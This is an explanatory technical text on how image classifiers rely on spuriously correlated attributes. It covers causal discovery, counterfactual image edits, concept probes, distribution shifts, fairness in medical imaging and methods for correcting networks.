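Sometimes an auditor can't edit the images but has the model's outputs and a record of each image's attributes. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use these data to separate attributes that influence predictions from those merely associated with them. They apply FCI, an existing algorithm that tests which variables are independent of each other, with and without holding others fixed, and returns a causal graph that fits the results. The only prior knowledge they supply is that the output causes none of the attributes.

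| Link in the graph | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → output | A influences the output |
| A ↔ output | A doesn't influence the output, but an unrecorded common cause links them |
| A ∘→ output | A influences the output, or an unrecorded common cause links them, or both |

Their simulation shows how this can work. The images contain circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars, and they built the classifier so that its output depends only on the bars. Horizontal bars make triangles more likely, so triangles correlate with the output. Circles also make triangles more likely (in images without a horizontal bar, 33% rather than 12%), but they are unrelated to the bars. The researchers then left the horizontal bars out of the records to simulate an attribute that nobody had thought to note.

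If triangles influenced the output, circles would correlate with it too, because a circle in an image makes a triangle more likely. Circles don't correlate with the output, so something else must link triangles to it. FCI correctly drew triangle ↔ output, from which the auditor can also infer that an important attribute is missing from the records. It also correctly marked vertical bars as a possible influence on the output.

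This reasoning assumes that effects don't cancel out exactly. It also needs a recorded variable, like the circles, that affects the attribute and is otherwise unrelated to the output. If the records for the hair-only model contained only makeup and the output, the graph would show makeup ∘→ output, which doesn't settle whether the model relies on makeup.

The results on real images are less clear. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data for a network that sorted bird photographs into nine groups. They list size, eye colour and bill shape among the most stable possible influences in one part of the paper, but name wing shape and wing pattern as the most stable in another.

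The most stable possible influences on a pneumonia network's output included fluid around the lung and collapsed lung tissue, which makes medical sense. But the X-rays without pneumonia all came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so these two signs appeared only in the pneumonia cases. Even if the network had recognised pneumonia by other signs, its outputs would have correlated with these two.

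### Selecting a moustache and setting one

Almost everyone with a moustache in CelebA is a man. A researcher who tests whether a gender classifier relies on moustaches by comparing portraits with and without them is therefore mostly comparing men with women.

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes an image generator that can either select faces with moustaches or set the moustache directly. One part generates a person's attributes in the order of a causal graph that the researchers supply, in which gender affects moustaches, and another part draws a face with those attributes. Selecting means generating many sets of attributes and keeping those that include a moustache, while setting means overriding only the step that generates the moustache attribute, which leaves gender unchanged.

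| Attribute | Also in the portrait | Share when selected | Share when set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache | Male | About 100% | 42% |
| Lipstick | Male | About 0% | 42% |
| Slightly open mouth | Smiling | 76% | 48% |
| Narrow eyes | Smiling | 59% | 48% |

The figures in the last column are the overall shares of men and of smiling people, because setting an effect in this graph doesn't change its cause. When Kocaoglu and colleagues set the moustache attribute, the generator produced images of women with moustaches, a combination absent from its training data.

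However, intervening on an attribute does change the attributes it causes. Setting gender to female in this graph also removes the moustaches. In a graph without an arrow from gender to moustache, the same intervention would produce some women with moustaches.

The measured effect of gender on a classifier's output depends on whether changing gender also changes how often moustaches appear. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for a face with a moustache and 0.1 for any other face, and that 10% of men and no women have moustaches. If the edit changes moustaches along with gender, the average output is 0.18 for men and 0.10 for women, an effect of 0.08. If the edit changes the rest of the face but leaves the moustache alone, the effect is zero. The first effect measures how differently the classifier treats men and women as they actually look. The second measures reliance, which is defined here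 with the rest of the image held fixed.

Carrying an edit through to the other attributes it should change also depends on having the right causal graph. Kocaoglu and colleagues took a version of their graph that linked every pair of attributes and reversed every arrow, and the generator still reproduced the attribute data almost perfectly. But in the reversed graph, setting a moustache would affect gender. As with the greenhouse table, both graphs fit the data but imply different effects of interventions.

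### What an edit has to hold fixed

An edit meant to measure a model's reliance on makeup should change the makeup and leave everything else visible as it was, including the hair, face shape and lighting. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, define a counterfactual image this way, with one factor changed and all others held fixed, and point out that such images get harder to generate as the factors become more strongly correlated.

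Changing one attribute alone is hard when it is strongly correlated with another, and strong correlations are the ones people most want to test. A generator trained on images in which almost only women wear makeup may also soften the jaw when it adds makeup. If a gender classifier's output then changes, the softer jaw may be the cause. Some attributes can't be changed alone even in principle, because giving a bald man blond hair, for example, also means he is no longer bald.

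Image generators also have trouble producing unusual pictures. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image model to generate pictures such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and many of the results were unusable. This is consistent with generators favouring familiar attributes, although the rejected images also included ambiguous and poor-quality ones.

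People can check the edits by hand. *CounterCount* (2026) made pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a cat's tails, and manually reviewed every pair. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) manually checked 141 automatically edited examples and found that 87.9% were correct. It also ran images through the generator without asking for any change. If the model's answer changes anyway, the likely reason is traces left by the generator.

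A crude edit can still be informative. In an example described by Sani and colleagues, Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a digital thermometer. After someone painted the skin light beige, the service labelled the photograph "monocular". This is only one picture, though, and the paint may have changed more than the apparent skin colour. Reddy and colleagues note that researchers have since used larger sets of edited faces to audit several companies' services.

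### From a dictionary direction to a verified flip

All of these tests require someone to think of the attribute first. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a long list of candidate attributes and uses edited images to find which ones the model relies on.

Their method uses a foundation model that turns an image into a list of numbers, z. A "dictionary" contains thousands of directions in the space of such lists. Ideally each direction stands for one visual idea, and a coefficient gives how strongly the idea is present in an image. For photographs, the researchers used a public dictionary with 6,144 directions. The procedure goes like this:

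1. **Find candidates.** The researchers approximate the classifier's score by a weighted sum over the dictionary's directions, fitted so that most weights are zero. The directions with non-zero weights are the candidates.
2. **Edit.** For each image and candidate, they move the coefficient c to a new value c′, so that the list becomes z′ = z + (c′ − c)v, where v is the direction. The new value is the highest or lowest that occurs in a set of real images, whichever should push the classifier towards the other class. If the approximation doesn't predict a changed decision, they skip that edit.
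3. **Decode.** An image generator turns z′ back into a picture. It reuses a code extracted from the original image, which is meant to preserve the pose, layout and texture.
4. **Verify.** The real classifier judges the new picture. The edit counts as a verified flip only if the decision changes and the foundation model confirms that the intended coefficient moved in the intended direction.

They then rank the directions by their verified flips. The classifier doesn't have to use the same foundation model as the dictionary, because it receives an ordinary picture.

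Verification changes the ranking a lot. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats that were spraying water and lifeboats that weren't. The water-jet direction correctly ranked first, with 444 predicted flips, 109 actual flips and 92 verified ones. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips (309), but only 4 were verified. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had used the same water-jet direction to choose the training images.

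Counting flipped decisions can also miss reliance. If an edit lowers an output from 0.95 to 0.55, the decision stays the same, although the attribute clearly affects the output. Bender and colleagues saw something like this in CelebA. Their classifier used both hair colour and gender, so after an edit to one, the other was still evidence for the original class, and the decision flipped about half the time.

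### Freight cars and passenger cars

One classifier was trained to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted shortcut. The direction that dominates these photographs is called "trains", which does not help distinguish the two classes. Ranking directions by verified flips instead puts "bin" first, followed by "tracks" and "graffiti".

An automatic labelling program generated the names, and the edited pictures show that they are misleading. The "bin" edits change the body of the car, so that direction is a legitimate sign of the class. The "tracks" direction represents a central view down a track receding into the distance, rather than rails in general. The edited picture often contains no railway car, and the classifier labels the empty track as a freight car.

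Earlier research had found that graffiti can act as a spurious sign of freight cars, which makes the ranking more credible. The tracks shortcut was new, with 40 verified flips. After one round of retraining on edited images, average accuracy across the four combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The 40 flips are harder to interpret. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the "tracks" edits often recompose the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. Verification confirms that the intended coefficient changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. If an edit removes a passenger car, its absence may explain part of the change in the output. An image of an empty track also has no correct label when the only choices are "freight car" and "passenger car".

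The gain in accuracy is some evidence that the shortcut was real, but the classifier made few mistakes to begin with. Among the test images with tracks, it misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

### Probes that detect the surroundings

TCAV and many related methods get their directions from concept probes, which are simple classifiers that detect an attribute, such as "horse", from a network's internal values. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a probe's accuracy does not prove it has found the right concept, though researchers often treat it as proof.

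They first trained a horse probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. Next, they collected horse-free images that the probe wrongly classified as containing horses. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other horse-free images, so none of its training images contained a horse. Finally, they tested both probes on new images with and without horses.

Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained without the concept were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The probes for "sink" and "toilet", different objects that often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44.

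The 74% may not all come from the surroundings. A donkey that the horse probe mistakes for a horse has a mane and four legs, which are good signs of a horse but not unique to horses. But other evidence does point to the surroundings. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, so if TCAV uses that probe, its score for "car" is partly a score for roads. The building probe often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

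Training a probe to match the object's outline helped. For cars, such probes responded more to shiny metal and less to the road. But even a perfect probe would show only that the network's internal values contain the concept, not that the network's output depends on it.

### Heatmaps and blacked-out pixels

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much that part contributed to the output. Sani and colleagues applied two popular heatmap methods, LIME and SHAP, to their bird and pneumonia networks. The maps highlighted much of the bird's body or large parts of the lung. A highlighted wing could mean that the network used the wing's shape, its pattern or the bird's size, since all of these occupy the same pixels.

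Blacking out the wing has the same problem, because it hides the shape and the pattern together. It also adds a black patch, which the network may never have seen in training and which may itself change the output. Changing one pixel at a time avoids the patch but can miss a large effect, because changing a single background pixel may make no difference to the output even if replacing the whole background would change it completely.

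Heatmaps can reveal that a network responds to the corner of an X-ray where a hospital puts its marker, but some attributes aren't in any particular place. Lighting affects every pixel, and no single patch contains the view down a receding track. User studies cited by Bender and colleagues also found that heatmaps helped people judge a model's decisions no more than the most similar training images did.

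### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about an image. Researchers can test its reliance on an attribute with the same kinds of edits. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. Qwen-3B, a small model, answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 images it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

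On ordinary photographs, this model's answers correlate well with the number of legs in the picture, but the edits show that the number of visible legs had almost no effect on the answers. The model apparently recognised the animal and gave the usual number of legs for that animal.

Other objects in a scene can mislead these models too. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) used edited images to measure how much the models depend on objects that usually appear together, and found that every mainstream model it tested was susceptible, to varying degrees.

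Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measure how much a model relies on the surrounding scene. They erase an object, such as a television, from a picture, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether there is a television. To control for models that answer "yes" to almost everything, which many such tests don't do, they also ask about an unrelated object that isn't in the edited picture. Reliance is the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second. If a model wrongly reports 60% of the erased objects and 50% of the unrelated ones, its reliance on the scene is only 0.10.

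One way to test whether a model relies on text in an image is to paste in a misleading word or sentence and compare the result with the result when the pasted text agrees with the picture. Both images contain added text, so the difference comes from what the text says. In two models, placebo edits changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

These measurements predicted models' mistakes on images without digital edits. One set of photographs showed objects with handwritten stickers that gave the wrong name. Across nine models not used to design the measure, those that relied more on pasted words tended to make more errors because of the stickers (a rank correlation of 0.93). Reliance on the scene also predicted which models reported objects that were absent from ordinary photographs, even after accounting for their tendency to answer "yes".

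A model that relies heavily on one of these cues doesn't necessarily rely on the other. Across 18 models, reliance on text and reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict reliance on the scene well either. The models' error rates on questions about random objects were almost unrelated to how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15).

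## When relying on a correlated attribute is an error

A network can rely heavily on an attribute without making more mistakes. If aphids predict wilting wherever the gardener uses the network, relying on them helps. Relying on an attribute becomes an error when something changes between the training photographs and the later ones (a distribution shift), or when the user needed a different kind of evidence. The causal graph determines which changes cause mistakes.

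### What breaks an 82% rule

The rule "predict wilting when the leaf has aphids" is right for the 410 wilting plants with aphids and the 410 upright plants without them, so its accuracy on the original 1,000 photographs is 82%. In each row below, one thing about the greenhouse changes and the rest of the graph stays the same.

| Graph | What changes | Share of plants with aphids that wilt | Accuracy of the rule |
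|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y | Only 10% of plants have aphids | 82% | 82% |
| Y→A | Only 10% of plants wilt | 34% | 82% |
| A←C→Y | Only 10% of plants stand on the hot bench | 50% | 82% |
| A←C→Y | Aphids spread evenly over both benches | 50% | 50% |
| A←C→Y | Aphids now prefer the cool bench, as strongly as they used to prefer the hot one | 18% | 18% |
| A→Y | A new variety of plant wilts 18% of the time, with or without aphids | 18% | 50% |
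| Y→A | The gardener sprays wilting plants, so only 18% of them have aphids | 50% | 50% |

The first three rows cover the second greenhouse again. The rule's accuracy stays at 82% in all three, but its alarms are as reliable as before only under A→Y. Under Y→A, about two thirds of the alarms are now false, and predicting "not wilting" for every plant would be 90% accurate.

When the correlation comes from a common cause, the rule fails more visibly if the link between aphids and heat changes. It does no better than chance if aphids spread evenly over both benches, and much worse than chance if they move to the cool bench.

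The last two rows show that a correlation produced by direct or reverse causation can still change if the mechanism changes. This happened under reverse causation in Colored MNIST, where the program chose the colours differently in the test set.

### Names for the shifts

Castro and colleagues name the main changes that can occur between training and use. They distinguish the patient's anatomy from the image, which is a scanner's imperfect record of it.

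| Shift | Kind of prediction | What changes | Can one correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Causal | The mix of patients | Usually no need |
| Annotation shift | Causal | How annotators label the same image | Probably only by relabelling |
| Prevalence shift | Anticausal | How common each label is | Yes, given the new rate |
| Manifestation shift | Anticausal | How a disease affects the anatomy | Only with strong assumptions |
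| Acquisition shift | Either | How the anatomy turns into pixels | Partly, for example by aligning the images and normalising their brightness |

In the greenhouse, a drop in aphids under A→Y is a population shift, and a drop in wilting under Y→A is a prevalence shift. Spraying the wilting plants is a manifestation shift because it changes how wilting manifests. The new plant variety changes P(Y|A), so it has the same mathematical form as an annotation shift, though nobody has changed how they label plants.

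A population shift is harmless only if the training images cover the kinds of patients the model will be used on. For patients of a kind missing from the training data, no shift in this table is guaranteed to be harmless. An overly simple model may also fit the common cases at the expense of the rare ones. The usual remedy is to weight each training image by how much more common such images are in the new setting than in the training data.

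Several shifts can happen at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients. The hospital that then uses it has ordinary scanners and patients of all ages, so an acquisition shift and a population shift occur together.

Researchers can also cause a shift themselves. If they balance a training set so that half of its images show a rare disease, they create a prevalence shift. Unless they correct for it, the model's predicted probabilities of disease will be far too high in the clinic.

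The table has no row for common causes. Castro and colleagues note that people often treat such tasks like anticausal ones, but this only partly works in the greenhouse. When 10% of plants stand on the hot bench, 18% of all plants wilt. Correcting the classifier for that new rate, as if wilting caused aphids, gives plants with aphids a 50% chance of wilting, which happens to be right. It gives clean plants a chance of less than 5%, but the true figure is 11%.

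### Two meanings of "independent of the hospital"

A common way to stop a network from using the hospital an X-ray came from is to penalise it during training whenever its scores are statistically related to the hospital. The penalty could require the scores to have the same distribution at every hospital, either across all patients or only among patients with the same label. Depending on the causal structure, a good network may satisfy one condition and violate the other.

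The first example is an anticausal task, detecting pneumonia in patients from two hospitals. Half the patients at the northern hospital have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the southern one. A network that responds only to the lungs gives a high score to 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, at both hospitals. Overall, it gives a high score to 45% of patients in the north and 17% in the south. This difference arises only because pneumonia is more common in the north, so a penalty for it would penalize the network for detecting the disease. The sensible requirement is that scores have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the same label.

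In one example of a causal task, the label is a doctor's grade for a skin lesion. Two clinics photograph similar lesions, half of which have an irregular border. Doctors at the strict clinic call 90% of the irregular lesions and 30% of the regular ones "suspicious", while doctors at the lenient clinic do so for 60% and 10%. A network that responds only to the border gives a high score to half the lesions at each clinic. Among lesions labelled "suspicious", however, it gives a high score to 75% at the strict clinic and 86% at the lenient one. The sensible requirement here is that scores be equal across the clinics overall, because requiring equal scores among lesions with the same label would penalise a network that does what it should.

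In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite several works, including the formal results in Veitch and colleagues' *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (2021), as evidence that the value of enforcing such a condition depends on the causal structure. Someone who adds a penalty without drawing a causal graph is therefore still making a causal assumption.

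### Three ways a group can affect the label

Many disputes about correlated attributes concern groups of people. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) consider a sensitive attribute A, such as age, sex or race. They divide the image into X_Z, which contains the visible effects of the disease Z, such as a skin lesion, and X_A, which contains the visible effects of A, such as skin colour. Y is the recorded label, which may differ from the true disease.

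They call a dataset unbiased if X_A doesn't help to predict Y once X_Z is known. The dataset can fail this test in three basic ways:

- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different in different groups.
- **Annotation:** people or programs label the groups by different standards.

"Biased" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean unjust. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a fair and an unfair medical example of each.

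| Difference between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease | Racial groups have unequal access to the skin clinic that supplies the data |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Clinics in some places refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced |
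| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | A language model extracts labels more accurately from English reports than from Spanish ones |

The two examples in each row can produce the same data, so no statistical test on the images and labels can distinguish them. But they should be handled in opposite ways. A network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should use signs of age, because training it to ignore them would make its predictions worse. If it can't judge age well from the scan, it may be best to supply the patient's age separately. A network trained on the skin clinic's data should not learn that one racial group rarely has cancer, because the clinic saw too few of that group's patients to know.

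Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem, after the "no free lunch" theorems, which they cite to support the point that no model can perform perfectly in every possible setting. Any method for removing bias, and any metric for measuring it, relies on assumptions about the causal structure and about which causal routes are acceptable. The argument seems right, and it applies to a hospital's marker as much as to race.

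As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which someone will use the model, and asking whether the causal route would still exist there. If it wouldn't, the route is probably unfair. But unfair routes often persist. The clinic may be just as hard to reach next year, and a model that reproduced the inequality would then predict the clinic's records very well. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the setting to be hypothetical, but the ethical judgement is then made in choosing the setting.

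The remedies differ too. For an unfair difference in prevalence, they recommend collecting more data or rebalancing the groups. For inconsistent annotation, relabelling the images by a single standard may be the only option. For an unfair difference in presentation, they doubt that anything except collecting better data works in general.

### Why removing information can't help on matching data

Fair representation learning trains a network so that its internal values contain no information about the sensitive attribute. Researchers often do this by training a second network to predict the attribute from those values, and training the main network to make those predictions inaccurate.

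Jones and colleagues prove that the method can't improve predictions if the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. They define two goals. The method is "effective" if it removes information about the attribute that an ordinary network would have kept. It is "harmless" if what remains contains everything in the image that helps to predict the test labels. The proof goes roughly like this:

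1. Internal values without any information about A can depend only on X_Z, the effects of the disease.
2. A well-trained ordinary network uses X_A only if it helps to predict the label once X_Z is known. The method can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
3. Discarding X_A costs nothing only if it doesn't help to predict the test labels. The method can therefore be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
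4. If both sets come from the same distribution, they are either both biased or both unbiased, so the method can't be effective and harmless at once.

Suppose each of the two hospitals supplies half the X-rays. Among patients with a high lung score, 89% have pneumonia in the north, but only 47% in the south. A network that cannot identify the hospital predicts pneumonia for every high score and is right 87% of the time overall. A network that can identify the hospital predicts pneumonia only for northern patients with high scores, which raises its accuracy slightly, to 87.5%.

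If an epidemic then raises the pneumonia rate in the south to 50%, the network that uses the hospital still predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone there and is right for only half of them. The network that doesn't use the hospital is right for 85%, so using the hospital now lowers accuracy, although it helped when the test data matched the training data.

The proof's main assumption, made in its second step, may fail when there are too few training images. An ordinary network might then use X_A even though it doesn't help, and removing X_A could improve accuracy. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. The four steps also don't show that removing all information about the hospital would require the network to discard evidence of pneumonia. Even the lung-only network's scores contain some of this information, because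 the share of high scores differs between the north and the south.

They also tested the prediction on medical images, using eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When training and test images came from the same source, removing information about the attribute lowered accuracy or left it about the same in every combination, for both groups.

Several earlier comparisons found no consistent benefit from such methods, partly because they split one dataset at random into training and test images, so the correlation was equally useful in both.

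### When the image reveals the group

A network can treat two groups differently only if the image shows which group a person belongs to. Jones and Glocker call this subgroup separability, and show its role with a standard identity:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,a) × P(a|x)

The sum is over the groups a. If the image x makes the group obvious, P(a|x) is close to 1 for one group, and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the network applies the same average of the rules to every image.

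Suppose a dataset has two equally large groups, and 25% of the sick patients in one group are wrongly labelled healthy. In both groups, the signs visible on a particular X-ray mean disease 60% of the time. If the network can identify the mislabelled group, it learns a disease probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for that group and predicts "healthy". If it can't tell the groups apart, the correct labels in the other group lower the average error rate for sick patients to 12.5%, so it learns 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 and predicts "sick" for both groups.

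Jones and Glocker ran an experiment of this kind. They first measured how well networks could identify a patient's group in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.986, for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Next, they mislabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original labels, then tested them all on correctly labelled images.

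The wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in combinations with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly did not.

The pattern fits the theory, but the type of image differed along with separability and could be a confounder. Every combination above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and every one below it used photographs of skin or the retina. A stronger test would vary how visible the group is within one type of image.

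Separability also seems to affect how well the remedies work. Jones and colleagues created biased training sets by removing half of the sick patients in one group, mislabelling half of them or blurring half of their images. They then compared ordinary training with fair representation learning, which removes information about the group, on unbiased test images. Removing this information could raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the group was easy to identify, but it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when the group was hard to identify, perhaps because the network could remove that information only by discarding signs of the disease.

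The method worked best on the blurred images, which simulated a difference in presentation, and helped little with differences in prevalence or annotation. This is surprising because *No Fair Lunch* had suggested the method for differences in prevalence and identified no general remedy for differences in presentation. But blurring is a crude substitute for a disease that looks different in different people, so the result may not carry over to real cases.

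### Only causes, or any stable correlate?

Limiting a classifier to attributes that cause the label would rule out almost every visible sign of a disease. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, as the example of the new plant variety shows. The limit has some appeal when the label is an annotation, since the visible reasons for an annotator's decision are in the picture.

Even the looser standard of relevance, which papers often mean by "causal", is harder to apply than it sounds. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, study the problem in text, using two quantities:

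- The **probability of necessity** is how likely the label is to change if one replaces the feature, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is how likely the label is to appear if one adds the feature, in examples that have neither.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" is necessary, because removing it often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but adding it doesn't reliably produce any particular label. Researchers have called both kinds of feature spurious, even though a model should ignore the director's name and must use "not".

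A feature of an image can be necessary for a label without being enough to determine it. A handwritten 8 needs its upper loop, because erasing it leaves some other shape, but a 9 has an upper loop too. A network that calls everything with an upper loop an 8 is making a mistake, but a network that ignores loops would also be making one. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a language model's internal representations significantly hurt its performance.

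Their distinction also makes tests of reliance harder to interpret. Language models often predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. On high-overlap sentence pairs where that prediction is wrong, one model was right 56.2% of the time in a specially written test set and 93.6% in ordinary data. The test set also used unfamiliar grammar, such as passive sentences, so the model's low score on it may not be due to word overlap alone.

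On a second view, relying on any stable correlation is acceptable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and how bright the night is. Brighter nights don't cause larger tides, but brightness could still predict them fairly well. The graph is the same as for the hot bench, but a gardener can easily move a plant and nobody can move the moon.

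This position handles effects and common causes well, but it needs to specify the settings in which a correlation must be stable. For example, a hospital's marker is a stable predictor within that hospital even though it is useless elsewhere. Requiring stability in every conceivable setting would rule out every correlation, because one can always imagine a setting where it fails.

Relying on a stable correlation can also be objectionable. Most nurses are women and most heads of large companies are men, so an image generator that draws them that way reproduces a real and lasting pattern. Bell and Wang point out that people can still reasonably criticise it for reinforcing stereotypes.

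### Four objections to one marker

Bell and Wang examined how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. They coded 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Most used one or more of four standards, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames.

| Frame | What a correlation should do | Papers | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Hold in new data | 126 | Which new data |
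| Relevance | Have something to do with the task | 104 | What exactly the task is |
| Harmfulness | Not harm people | 80 | Which harms count |
| Human-likeness | Be one that a person would use | 53 | Which people, and whether to imitate them |

The pneumonia network's reliance on hospital markers is an error under all four frames. The marker isn't part of the disease, it doesn't predict pneumonia at other hospitals, a missed diagnosis could hurt a patient, and a doctor wouldn't use it. When the frames agree like this, it hardly matters which one a researcher uses.

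In other cases the tests disagree. If a network found a real sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed, it would fail only the test of human-likeness, and most patients would welcome it. The link between blond hair and gender in CelebA involves a sensitive attribute. Bell and Wang think using it is unlikely to do much representational harm, but a model that relies on it still generalizes badly to blond men.

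Relevance can also depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one of its pictures shows a person posing with a catch. Only the fish is relevant if "tench" is the correct answer, but the photographer may have thought of it as a picture of the person.

The counts come from the authors' own coding of published papers that may not reflect what researchers think privately. Still, the low number of causal definitions is striking, because researchers in this field so often say they aim to find causal features.

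Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". This is partly right, because someone has to choose the task and the setting. Once they have, much of the rest is a matter of fact. For example, the rule's accuracy falls to 18% if the aphids move to the cool bench.

The most convincing position is therefore to judge an attribute by the model's purpose and use the causal graph to work out the consequences. The purpose determines which changes to expect and whether the prediction must be independent of what doctors already suspect. The graph then shows whether the correlation will hold under those changes. A chest drain can therefore be a fair clue in an archive search but a bad one in screening. The drawback is that a verdict for one use doesn't transfer to another, so a hospital that buys a network has to judge the attributes again for its own use.

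### Correcting a network

Once someone decides that a network shouldn't use an attribute, they can retrain it in several ways. Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods, and most of their datasets had 1,000 images. In the hardest version, the attribute matched the label 98% of the time, which left only eight training images for each of the two rare combinations of attribute and label.

Their methods work as follows:

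- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight during training to groups on which the network does badly.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal values that represents the attribute, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
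- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** uses edited images and a teacher.

Bender and colleagues used the last method to fill CelebA's rare groups. A program edits each image until the network's output changes. A teacher, either a human expert or another network, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If a bolder watermark makes the network output "smiling" for a portrait of a woman who isn't smiling, the teacher rejects the new label. The edited portrait goes into the training set with the label "not smiling", and the network trains again.

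The table gives average accuracy on test images over the four combinations of label and attribute. "98%" marks the hardest version. In the milder version of the tumour data, only one combination was rare.

| Task and correlated attribute | Before | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark (98%) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
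| Blond hair, gender (98%) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour, hospital (98%) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour, hospital (milder) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage, follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Edited images gave the best average in six of the nine datasets, and most methods helped at least slightly on most datasets. The ranking is less certain than these results suggest, partly because the teacher was a network trained on data without the correlation, which gave the edited-image method information that the others didn't have. The other methods received correct group labels, which are also rare in practice. Reweighting normally uses images held out from the original training, but here it had to reuse training images. Bender also helped to develop the winning method.

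No method was reliable everywhere. On the milder tumour data, edited images left average accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

On the hardest tumour data, the uncorrected network was right for 99% of the validation images, which contained the same correlation as the training images, but for only 55.3% of the images in a balanced test set. Someone choosing between networks by validation accuracy would have had no reason to correct this one.

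Measuring accuracy by group avoids the problem, but it was unreliable here because each rare group had only two validation images. Bender and colleagues suggest instead using the share of edits that the teacher accepts. This measure needs no group labels, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the edits.

### Someone has to choose the attribute

Four of the five methods need labels for the unwanted attribute. Delzer and Bender tried to generate them with a program that groups images by their heatmaps. The program worked well on simple artificial images, which it grouped by background brightness. It tended to group the portraits by background colour instead of gender, and tuning never produced usable gender labels. In one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures.

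The program wasn't necessarily wrong, since the background and the black bar may also have been correlated with the labels, and the network may have used them. But the researchers had designated gender and the hospital as the attributes to correct, and the heatmaps contained no information about that choice.

The follicle data show how much depends on that choice. Follicles are small structures in the ovary that contain egg cells, and the task is to tell resting ones from growing ones. Experts do this by looking at the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly, the same percentage as the aphid rule.

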